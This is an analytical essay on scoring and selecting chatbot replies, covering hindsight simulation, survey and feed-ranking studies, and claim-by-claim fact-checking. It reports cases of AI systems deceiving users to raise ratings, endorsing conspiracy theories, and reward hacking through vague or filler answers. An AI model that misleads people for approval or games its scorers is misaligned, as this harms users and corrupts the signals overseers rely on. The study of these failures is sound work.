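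An error that raised every reply's score equally would do no harm here, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. But the order can change if people disappointed by one reply are less likely to answer. By the invented scores, 35 of every 100 people who received A would endorse it after a year, compared with 70 of every 100 for B. Suppose that everyone answers except some of the people A disappointed. If fewer than 15 of those 65 answer, A appears to have more than 70% endorsement and ranks above B. People who lost their savings on an app's advice, for example, may delete the app and never answer. Engineers can give more weight to answers from groups that rarely respond, but this doesn't help if the disappointed users in a group are the ones who don't answer. Paying a random sample of former users to answer would be a better check.

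Money is a smaller obstacle. Gebreegziabher and colleagues paid each participant $40 to $100, or $4.50 to $11 per pair of ratings, and that payment also covered a daily diary. At that rate, 10,000 pairs would cost $45,000 to $113,000, a small sum for a large AI company. A small company might prefer simulated outcomes, which avoid the wait and much of the cost.

### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, developed a way of training chatbots on simulated outcomes. The initials stand for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their model, the user talks to the chatbot until step k and then acts on what they heard for N further steps. What the user gets out of those steps is their utility:

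U = Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t is what the user does, and θ stands for the user's preferences. The function r gives the reward that someone with those preferences receives. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less.

A user who rates the conversation as it ends doesn't know U and has to predict it. Liang and colleagues call the predicted utility the foresight value:

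foresight value = E[U], with the state of the world drawn from the user's beliefs

The reply helps to form those beliefs, so it can raise the foresight value by making the user believe something false. The hindsight value takes the state of the world from a simulator instead:

hindsight value = E[U], with the state of the world drawn from the simulator

If the simulator isn't shown the reply, the reply can't distort the simulator's model of the world and can raise the hindsight value only by changing what the user does. Even if the simulator is inaccurate, the chatbot has no incentive to deceive the user, because the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

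Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television and a chatbot claims that a cheap 4K set has 8K resolution. A suitable set at the lowest price is worth 1 to the shopper and an unsuitable one is worth −1. If the shopper is 90% sure of the claim, the foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The hindsight value is −1, because the simulator uses the resolution in the product's specifications, which is 4K.

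Liang and colleagues also prove that looking further ahead makes the comparison more accurate. If each step's reward lies between r_min and r_max, stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference between two systems by at most:

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 for N = 0, about 1.1 for N = 20 and about 0.05 for N = 50. If the café simulation ended on opening night, it would leave out most of what matters.

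### The shopping experiments

In the main task, a chatbot advises a shopper who is choosing between three versions of a product, such as three televisions. Each version has a price and eight features. The chatbot can see all this information, but the shopper has to ask for it. The shopper needs one particular feature and may also want to pay as little as possible. Liang and colleagues measure the result by "true utility". Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the needed feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

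A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper to generate the training data. It talked to two stores' chatbots and chose the store with the better service. In one version it chose right after the conversations, and in the other it chose after deciding whether to buy something and learning how that had turned out. Usually it learned only whether its purchase had the needed feature, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight. They collected 10,000 comparisons for each task and used them to train two small chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

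With immediate feedback, Llama-2-7B learned to please the simulated shopper and mislead it. With one training method, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41, but true utility was 0.18. When the small model simulated the outcomes itself, true utility was still 0.12, so the method doesn't need a very good simulator, at least for a question as simple as whether a television has a certain feature.

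Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, with ten people per version in each of ten shopping scenarios. Each participant received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The study used this choice to measure regret.

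| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two models received almost the same immediate ratings, but the model trained on immediate feedback scored slightly higher despite serving people much worse. A company that saw only those ratings would have no good reason to prefer the honest model. After people learned the outcome, their ratings of the model trained on immediate feedback fell by more than a point, while their ratings of the honest model hardly changed. The differences in hindsight rating, true utility and regret are all statistically significant (p < .001).

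The setting favoured hindsight, however. Participants weren't spending their own money, they learned the outcome within minutes, and one fact settled whether the purchase was good. Real advice seldom has such a clear result. The training feedback came from a simulated shopper, although in a separate check it chose the same store as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios.

These experiments trained models, so applying their results to a selection layer requires a fairly small inference. In part of the work, Liang and colleagues trained a preference model on the hindsight comparisons and used its scores as the reward. A model of that kind could also score finished candidates, but the selection layer could only choose a truthful reply if the pool contained one. Choosing among four replies also optimizes the score less strongly than training does, so both the benefit and the room for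 gaming the score would probably be smaller.

A chatbot trained on partial hindsight could still mislead the shopper in one way. In a failure that Liang and colleagues present, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot says that only a $950 model is suitable, although a $770 model is too. The customer buys the $950 one, finds that its racks adjust, and has no reason to complain. True utility is 770/950, or 0.81, so the loss is modest, but the customer's rating would not reflect it. Full information about all three dishwashers would reveal the loss.

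Simulated people have weaknesses of their own. *OdysSim* (2026) describes models trained to imitate human behaviour, using judges that deducted points for mistakes. The models learned to give short, generic answers with fewer claims to check, until the developers corrected the reward. A simulated user with that habit would react similarly to every candidate reply, so small accidental differences would decide which one was selected. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may also miss the consequences of long, multi-stage decisions. For example, it might miss how investing in a friend's business affects the friendship.

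A more basic limit is that the definitions keep the user's preferences θ the same from the start of the conversation to the end of the simulation. In the model, a reply can change what the user believes about a television, which hindsight corrects for, but it can't change what the user wants from one. The result therefore covers false beliefs that a reply induces, but not values that it induces. Hindsight would not correct for reply C, which states the café's risk accurately but changes how the user feels about a loss.

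### False beliefs that users never discover

Even when a reply leaves the user with a false belief, selecting for later approval works only if the user finds out that the belief was false. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offer some evidence on this from conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, or to judge or act against their own values. They also looked for signs that this had happened, such as a user sending a message Claude had drafted and then writing that they regretted it.

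They applied these categories to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Compared with the average for all rated conversations, thumbs-up ratings were much less common where users showed signs of having acted or made value judgements against their own values. They were more common than average where users had adopted false beliefs, and where the conversation carried only a risk of any of these effects.

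The low ratings are partly a product of the method, because those conversations were often identified by expressions of regret. The high ratings for adopted false beliefs are more informative, because these users were pleased with conversations that left them believing something untrue. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a user's view of reality can become distorted without the user noticing. Their data are limited because people choose which conversations to rate, and a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down covers a whole conversation and doesn't show how the user would have rated a different reply.

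In a random sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, 0.048% (about one in 2,000) showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% showed signs that the user had taken an action they regretted. These are probably underestimates, since users who regret something may never return to the conversation to say so. A summary of about 50 of the false-belief cases describes people who ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Most of these people expressed continued belief rather than regret.

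The thumbs ratings are immediate reactions, so they don't directly measure what these users would have said a month later. But a user who still believes the theory after a month has no new reason to lower the rating. Later approval without information about the outcome can therefore miss errors that the user never discovers.

For the same reason, a lack of regret is hard to interpret. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over several sessions, asked participants whether they regretted the information they had shared or the decisions they had made. Those with personalised chatbots did not report significantly more regret than the control group. Personalisation may have done no harm, or participants may not have noticed the harm.

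Advice against doing something is especially hard to check. If B persuades the user not to invest, they may never learn how the investment would have done. The shopping study had the same problem, because participants who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. A cautious reply can therefore keep a good rating because the user never sees what they missed, whereas a user who follows advice to go ahead sees the result.

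*Learning through Discernment* (2026), on small models that learn from their users, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. It also proposes learning from what people do later, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking, which can reveal problems the user couldn't see at first. For advice, the company could first tell users what it has since learned, such as that a claim in the reply was false, and then ask for a rating. But if the company can check the claim itself, it can score replies for accuracy instead of relying on the user's rating.

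### Three standards for one reply

Even when the outcome is fully known, the company has to choose whose standard the later verdict should use. The user's standard after the conversation is the easiest to measure. It also arguably respects the user most, since they have lived with the advice and may have thought hard about it. But ratings by that standard can rise for reasons unrelated to the advice. In *Tailored to you*, participants rated the chatbot as slightly more competent with each session, whether or not it personalised its replies. They may have learned to use it better or just got used to it.

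People also adjust their wants to their circumstances. The philosopher Jon Elster called such wants adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Adaptive preferences form without the person intending or noticing it, unlike changes that people deliberately make in their own character. Someone who has lost their savings has a strong motive to decide that the experience was worth the money, even if no chatbot suggested it. Later ratings will therefore tend to understate the harm of bad advice, and C encourages the same adjustment in advance.

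A survey could also ask users about the change in their feelings. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have second-order desires, or desires about what to desire. One of his examples is an addict who wants a drug and also wants to be free of wanting it. By analogy, the company could ask C's readers whether they are glad to have become less troubled by losing money, as well as whether they are glad they invested. Some will say that the reply talked them into a feeling they would rather not have. But Frankfurt's account concerns how a person's desires fit together now, not where they came from. If C also made users admire people who take risks, they will approve of the new feeling, and their answers about it will favour C as much as their answers about investing.

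The company can instead judge the outcome by the standard the user held before the conversation. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind theories that define a person's good by their desires is that the goals by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to their own. Likewise, a value that the selection layer has just instilled in the user to raise its score seems a poor basis for judging the layer.

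The company can avoid preserving the user's factual mistakes by combining the user's earlier values with later knowledge. This resembles Peter Railton's 1986 theory that a person's good is what they would want their actual self to want if they had full and vivid knowledge of themselves and their situation and made no errors in reasoning. Rosati (1995) calls such theories, in which the informed self advises the ordinary one, "Ideal Advisor" accounts and traces them back through Richard Brandt and John Rawls to Henry Sidgwick. The true utility measure in the shopping experiments is a small-scale example of combining values with later knowledge, since it uses a requirement the shopper had from the start and facts the shopper learned only later, if at all.

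The two standards give different winners in the café example.

| Reply | Standard held after the conversation | Standard held before it, with later facts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A, B and D don't change how the user feels about loss, so their scores stay the same. C's score falls to 0.50 because it urges more people to invest, and by their old standard they mind losing the money, so the layer now sends B. C still scores above A because its readers knew the risk.

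A product can estimate the earlier standard by asking users, before it answers, what they would count as a good result. For the café, it might ask how much they could lose without regretting the attempt. Many people won't know, and few want a questionnaire before every answer. Or a rater could see the user's earlier messages and the simulated outcome but not the reply, so that the reply can't change the rater's standard. This needs no extra effort from the user, but the rater has to guess the user's values from a few messages.

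Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, objects that the informed adviser can't do what the theory requires. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, he argues that the limitations the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, part of what opening a café means to someone may be that they don't know how it will turn out. An adviser who has seen every possible outcome may find their hope naive or their fear pointless. It isn't obvious why this adviser's preferences should decide what is good for the person who still feels that hope and fear.

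The objection is strong against full information as a definition of a good life. It is weaker against a score that adds a few facts, such as whether the café closed and what the user lost, because most people can learn such facts and remain recognisably themselves. It is strong again when someone asks a chatbot whether to have a child or leave a religion, because the knowledge that would settle the question might also change how they judge it. For those decisions, no one can know enough to justify a single number for what the user's earlier self would endorse.

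The earlier standard also penalises welcome learning, and better information doesn't fix this. Suppose someone asks for help in winning an argument with their sister, and one candidate reply leads them to see that her feelings matter more to them than winning does. The reply fails by the values they started with, because they don't win, but a month later they call it the best advice they ever had. Like C, it scores low by the earlier standard and high by the later one, so a layer that rejects C for that pattern will reject this reply too. People go to teachers, therapists and friends partly to have their values changed, and a chatbot that selected replies strictly by the earlier standard would be poor at helping them.

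How the change came about may separate these cases better than the scores do. The company could tell the user how the layer chose the reply and then ask for a verdict. Some of C's readers might withdraw their approval on learning that the software picked C because people who read it mind less about losing money, and if C's score fell below 0.70, the software would pick B. The person who quarrelled with their sister would probably still approve on learning that the software picked that reply because others in similar quarrels were glad to have considered the other side. These reactions are guesses, because neither Liang and colleagues nor Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked users for verdicts of this kind.

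This third standard also has support in the debate about informed advisers. Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that what my informed self could reasonably want me to want depends on what information it could reliably convey to me. A company can convey a short explanation of how the software chose a reply, but the explanation has to be true, and engineers often don't know why a trained model scores one text above another. They may see that C scores well without knowing that it works by changing how people feel about loss.

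The wording of the explanation can also sway the answer. Loeb (1995) criticises theories of informed desire for defining it causally, as what a person would come to want after receiving the information. Presenting the same facts differently can produce different desires. "We chose this reply because it helps people cope with loss" may describe C as accurately as the less flattering version, and the company that writes the explanation has an interest in the result.

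Disclosure also doesn't help someone whose values have changed completely. Bob, once converted, might be grateful to learn that the AI system had converted him on purpose. And if the company trained its scorer to predict approval after disclosure, the layer would start to favour replies whose selection sounds good when explained. Disclosure may work better as an occasional check that is never used in the score. The company could explain the choice of reply to a random sample of users, compare their ratings with those of users given no explanation, and examine the kinds of reply where the ratings differ most.

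## Ranking by what users say they value: evidence from social media feeds

Instead of waiting a year for users' verdicts, a company can ask people what they want to see and rank by their answers. Researchers have tried this on social media feeds, where the selection layer chooses posts instead of replies. Feeds usually score posts by predicted engagement. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Ranking by engagement relies on what economists call revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour, while asking people what they want gives their stated preferences. Researchers have compared the two on feeds with real people and real posts.

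### How engagement and usefulness come apart

A company that wants to help its users can still harm them by maximising engagement. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

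In their model, a user with two selves views a stream of items. The impulsive self reacts at once. With probability p it likes an item, and the user then moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. The deliberate self decides whether to open the app at all, and whether to stay whenever the impulsive self isn't interested. After each item, the deliberate self still wants more with probability q. While it wants more, it gets an average value of v from each item, and afterwards it gets nothing. For each item viewed, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

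On average, the deliberate self wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding these together gives:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, the deliberate self foresees this and the user stays away.

Suppose q is 0.8 and W is 1, so the deliberate self wants five items. The table shows what happens as the company makes its content more moreish. In one case, an item's value stays at 2. In the other, it rises with p, as it might for content that is both harder to stop consuming and more enjoyable.

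| Moreishness p | Items viewed per visit | Utility if v = 2 | Utility if v = 2 + p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 5.75 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 14 | −4, so the user stays away | 0.5 |

When the value stays at 2, raising p lengthens visits and makes the user worse off, until p passes 5/6 and the user abruptly quits. Engagement peaks just before that, when the user views ten items a visit and gets zero utility. When the value rises with p, some moreishness helps the user. Utility peaks when p is about 0.55, then falls while visits keep getting longer.

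The company can't tell from the length of a visit how well the user is doing. A user who views eight items can get a utility of 2, as in the table, or 8 if p is zero and the deliberate self wants eight items.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is strictly worse for the user than the most useful content, it must either be more moreish or hold the deliberate self's interest for longer while giving less value per item. Their example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. When p is zero, ten items worth 1.3 each give a utility of 3, while five items worth 2 each give 5.

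They also prove that engagement is a good target if no content is very moreish and all content is about equally valuable. If p never exceeds α, and v always stays within β of some typical value v₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most:

2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

Here T is the number of items the user would view if the company chose the best content for the user. With α and β both at 0.05, v₀ at 2 and T at 5, the loss is at most about 0.6 out of a utility of roughly 5.

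A company could run small surveys to find out which situation it is in. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether changes that raise engagement also raise reported satisfaction, or asking users how long they had meant to stay. At a p of 0.75, the user in the table wanted five items and viewed eight. But a company shouldn't simply minimise unintended viewing, because a user who never opens the app does none, and when value rises with p, the user is best off viewing slightly more than they meant to.

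In the model, the user's real preferences are those of their deliberate self, and they never change. Because the feed can waste the user's time but can't change what they value, a company in the model could safely rank by whatever the deliberate self asks for. With real people, that is safe only if the feed doesn't affect what they ask for.

### Ranking tweets by what readers wanted

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 to compare what the platform's ranking selected with what users wanted. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They also rated each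 political tweet's partisanship, its hostility to the other side and how it made them feel about each side. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

The tweets selected by Twitter's ranking expressed more anger than the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 each. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. After reading the selected tweets, people felt worse about their opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08).

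Participants said they wanted the tweets the ranking chose only slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they wanted the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so engagement and stated preference conflicted for political tweets.

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from participants' answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. Tweets in the resulting timelines expressed more happiness than those in Twitter's, and less anger, partisanship and hostility.

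However, partisanship fell almost entirely because the new timelines contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility fell because they contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The new timelines also did not differ significantly from Twitter's in how they made readers feel about either side. Ranking by stated preference removed much of what people disliked but kept the hostility they were comfortable with. An assistant that ranked replies this way might stop sending flattery that users find cloying but keep insulting their political opponents.

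Milli and colleagues caution that they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, about half of them selected by Twitter's engagement ranking. People might welcome civil tweets from the other side if the pool contained more of them. The selection was also mild, since the new timeline included about half the pool. The selection used each person's actual answers, whereas a real platform would have to predict the answers for most posts, which would add errors.

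The researchers also tried breaking ties according to whether a tweet was hostile to the other side. This greatly reduced that hostility compared with both original timelines, without showing readers more from their own side. Participants' answers suggest that many would have accepted a less hostile feed, but the researchers had to add that aim themselves.

A more recent experiment found fewer signs of one-sidedness. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Each chose one of three invented users (a liberal activist, an undecided eighteen-year-old or a young conservative), described the values that person's ideal feed should reflect, and built a feed from 15 real Facebook posts. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their engagement on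 Facebook.

The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did (p = .01), which means participants tended to rank the most engaging posts low. Their feeds also had more posts from credible sources near the top than the engagement feed did, although the difference shrank further down because both feeds ranked the same 15 posts. The mix of left-leaning and right-leaning sources (cross-cutting exposure) was about the same in both.

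The study was small and its participants were unusual. Kim and colleagues selected people who had engaged with low-quality news in a mock feed but given such posts little or no place in their ideal feed, and they excluded four who showed no such gap. The 15 posts deliberately mixed political views and included both reliable and unreliable sources, which makes it easier to find a sharp contrast between people's ideal feeds and what they engage with. Participants were also choosing for an imaginary eighteen-year-old, and people may well recommend more balance to someone that age than they want for themselves, which would explain much of the difference from the Twitter result.

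Four participants produced something close to an engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a company would or trying to hold the user's attention with controversy. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which American news outlets were reliable. Users can value accuracy without being able to recognise it, so the posts or replies they choose may not be accurate.

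### Asking before the user reads, or after

After reading each tweet, the Twitter participants said what they wanted. Their answers were more deliberate than clicks, but a tweet could still get a higher score by changing what the reader wanted. A company can avoid this by asking people about their values in advance and using software to find posts that express those values.

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a system that ranks posts using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic human values, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model, GPT-4o, rates how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and a post's score is the sum of its ratings multiplied by these weights. On posts that people had also rated, GPT-4o's ratings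 were on average slightly closer to the human consensus than an individual rater's were.

In two experiments in 2025, researchers reranked people's own Twitter feeds. The first used a questionnaire to identify 141 participants' most important values, then ranked their feeds by one value at a time. When participants saw this feed beside Twitter's without labels, they correctly picked the one containing more of the value 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 participants used sliders to choose how much weight to give their values. They recognised their feed 73% of the time after changing one slider and about 62% after changing several.

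The new rankings were almost unrelated to Twitter's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Twitter's feeds were strongest in pleasure and novelty, while participants' settings showed more posts about caring for others. The experiments tested only whether people could recognise a feed ranked by their values, not whether they preferred it over time or were better off with it.

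A score like this has a weakness for an assistant even if it doesn't change the user. Suppose the person asking about the café weights independence at 1 and personal security at 0.5. With invented ratings, the four replies score as follows.

| Reply | Independence | Personal security | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 6.5 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 3 |

C scores highest because it celebrates going one's own way. B does more for the user's independence by leaving the decision to them, but it mentions independence less. The score passes the test of not rewarding influence, because the user set the weights before reading and C's score doesn't depend on how C affects them. The score still favors the reply that pressures the user, because GPT-4o's ratings measure which values a text expresses, not whether the text serves them.

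Surveys taken after reading are easier to run at scale, but their wording matters a lot. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared three questions that Meta asked users in 18 countries immediately after recommending a video: whether the video was worth their time, how well it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each question received between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers. The surveys covered both watched and skipped videos, and the researchers reweighted the answers to correct for differences between people who responded and people who didn't.

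Bakhshi and colleagues favour the question about returning because its answers best predicted whether users came back the next day. They trained a model to predict the answers and used it to adjust scores in the last stage of a feed's ranking. They report that this improved engagement, retention and content quality in a 14-day test.

The survey was careful, but it had users forecast their behaviour rather than say what they value. Someone who can't keep away from an app can truthfully answer "very likely". These forecasts had a correlation of only 0.63 with answers about whether a video was worth the viewer's time, so the choice of question can change what gets selected. A company that chooses its question by how well it predicts return visits is still selecting for return visits, even though the data comes from a survey.

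### What carries over to assistants

Both ways that engaging content can be worse for the user have close equivalents in chat. A reply that ends with a question the user feels obliged to answer is moreish. An assistant that spreads one answer over six messages holds the user's interest for longer but gives less value in each message. The model may also help explain the thirty-day test at Chai, where the label that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least.

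A feed, however, chooses among posts that other people wrote, mostly for a general audience. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a host serving chips, and remark that it stretches the metaphor to imagine a host who can bioengineer the chips to maximise how many a guest eats. A model that generates replies is closer to that host, because it writes each reply for one person in response to that person's message. If engineers also give it the user's stated values, it can appeal to those values in every candidate reply, including ones that serve the user badly.

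Ranking a feed differs from selecting an assistant's reply partly in degree, because a feed draws on a far larger pool than the four or sixteen candidates an assistant might generate. People who post on social media also learn what the ranking favours, and Milli and colleagues note that this may change what they write.

Some stated values are also hard to apply to a single reply. One of Kim and colleagues' participants placed Fox News next to CNN so the invented user would see both, and others judged balance across the whole feed. Best-of-n sends only one reply, so a user's wish for a range of views can affect the choice only if individual replies contain that range or the scorer uses earlier replies in the conversation.

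People may also state the values that sound good. Kim and colleagues tried to limit this by having participants divide ten coins among eight posts, so that favoring one post left less for the others, and by having them build feeds for an invented user. The bias could even be useful for an assistant. If people ask for honest criticism partly because it sounds mature, ranking replies by that request would still counteract flattery, though many would dislike the result.

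A product's past influence on the people it surveys is harder to correct for. Milli and colleagues point out that users tend to follow accounts that the ranking shows them, so over time even their chronological timelines reflect the ranking. Similarly, months of conversation with an assistant could change the values that a user enters on sliders. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recommend letting users revise their settings when they choose to, but the revisions would reflect the assistant's influence as well as welcome changes.

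A company could at least measure the problem by randomly assigning new users to different scorers, asking them about their values at the start and again after several months, and comparing how the groups changed. If the groups' values diverged, the choice of scorer would be the likely cause.

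## Accuracy as the target

Accuracy about facts such as how often new cafés close looks like the safest replacement for the user's immediate reaction. Months of conversation with an assistant may change what a user values, but they don't change those facts, so a reply can't raise its accuracy score by changing the user.

Accuracy has at least three meanings, and selecting for each can lead to a different reply. A company could score the share of a reply's claims that are true, how much of the important information the reply covers, or how accurate the user's beliefs are after reading it. Most existing tools measure the share of true claims.

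### Checking a reply claim by claim

Tools such as FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore follow roughly the same procedure. A language model splits the reply into short claims, the software looks for evidence on each one, a language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, and a formula turns these decisions into one number.

Splitting a reply into claims is fairly reliable. SAFE rewrites vague references so that each claim makes sense alone, and VeriScore keeps only verifiable claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 replies. Only one claim misstated the reply, 13 needed more context, and three were missing. But the number of claims affects the score, as *DecMetrics* (2025) points out. A reply with one false sentence and one true one scores 0.50, and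 dividing the true sentence into four claims raises this to 0.80. A splitter can also correct a mistake as it rewrites, such as a wrong birth date, so that the checker approves a claim the reply didn't make.

Fact-checking software can miss the evidence for a true claim when it searches the wrong source. FActScore, built for biographies, compares claims with the subject's Wikipedia page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly names the director of the film *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore marks this claim as unsupported because the fact is on the film's page, not Flaherty's. VeriScore searches the web for each claim, which makes this mistake less likely.

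The decision about each claim goes wrong far more often. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how many unsupported claims various checkers wrongly accepted in two test datasets. EAVer is also the name of their own checker, which groups related claims and searches only when it is unsure.

| Checker | Searches per reply | Unsupported claims accepted, VeriFastScore data | Unsupported claims accepted, FaStFact-Bench |
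|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 69% | 42% |
| FActScore | 36 | 57% | 47% |
| SAFE | 107 | 64% | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 55% | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 38% | 36% |
| EAVer | 3 | 42% | 36% |

The three older tools, FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, accepted 47% to 66% of the claims they should have rejected, and even the best checkers accepted more than a third. The first set resembles EAVer's training data, so FaStFact-Bench, which people labelled, is the fairer test. On that set, Opus 4.8 made fewer of these errors without search than the three older tools did with search. An unsupported claim isn't always false, and the figures cover only extracted claims worded similarly to those on the reference list.

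The simplest formula for the last step divides the number of supported claims by the total. Suppose a checker accepts true claims at rate t and false ones at rate f. A reply in which a share P of the claims is true then gets an average score of:

tP + f(1 − P)

Suppose true claims score 0.9 on average (t) and false claims score 0.5 (f). A reply whose claims are 95% true then averages 0.88, and one whose claims are 50% true averages 0.70. The gap between them is 0.18, compared with 0.45 under perfect scoring, but the more accurate reply still tends to score higher.

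The checker's errors do more harm when the candidates are similarly accurate. Suppose each of four candidates makes one false claim, and the checker independently misses half of such claims. The chance that at least one candidate gets a perfect score is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, and the layer then sends a reply whose error the checker missed.

One clear advantage of checking claim by claim, rather than rating the whole reply, is that the checker sees each claim and some evidence without the reply's confident tone. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites earlier work in which an assertive tone distorted people's impressions of how many errors a reply contained. In the same paper, GPT-4o compared pairs of long replies as wholes, and its choice of the more factual one matched the reference answer 63% of the time with one set of instructions and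 78% with another.

### Empty replies and filler

Suppose the checker works perfectly and the café replies have these invented shares of true claims: 0.50 for A, 0.95 for B, 0.95 for C and 1.00 for D. The layer sends D, which has the least content of the four and so almost nothing that could be false.

Researchers have seen the same thing in training. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that a model rewarded only for the share of its claims that were true learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar shift to brief, uninformative replies.

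Chen and colleagues therefore built a reward with three parts. If F is the number of supported claims and T the total number, the reward is:

F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·R

The second part rewards detail. R is 1 if a language model prefers the reply to a reference reply, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much these two parts count.

The 1 in the first denominator avoids division by zero, but it also penalises very short replies. If D makes two claims, both true, the first part of its reward is 2/3, or 0.67. If B makes twenty claims, nineteen of them true, it gets 19/21, or 0.90, so B now scores higher than D on this part. However, a reply with forty true claims about the history of coffee houses would get 40/41, or 0.98. Chen and colleagues met this problem in an early experiment. Asked who Leon Wildes was, their model called him an immigration attorney, added that few details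 were available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The last part of the reward is meant to prevent such answers, but it relies on a model's judgement of the whole reply, which a persuasive reply can sway.

With this reward, Chen and colleagues report 23.1 percentage points fewer unsupported claims across six test sets and 23% more correct facts per answer. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) independently retrained one small model with each of five published methods, including this one. None was significantly more accurate than the original model, except in two cases in the tests of long answers. They ran Chen and colleagues' method for only a tenth of the published training steps, so their result doesn't refute it. But 36% of the biographies written by the model trained with that method contained true but irrelevant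 claims. Across all the methods that gave long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered the share of true ones by 4 to 15 percentage points. Changing just the judge, the evidence source or the target number of claims changed the scores more than any training method did.

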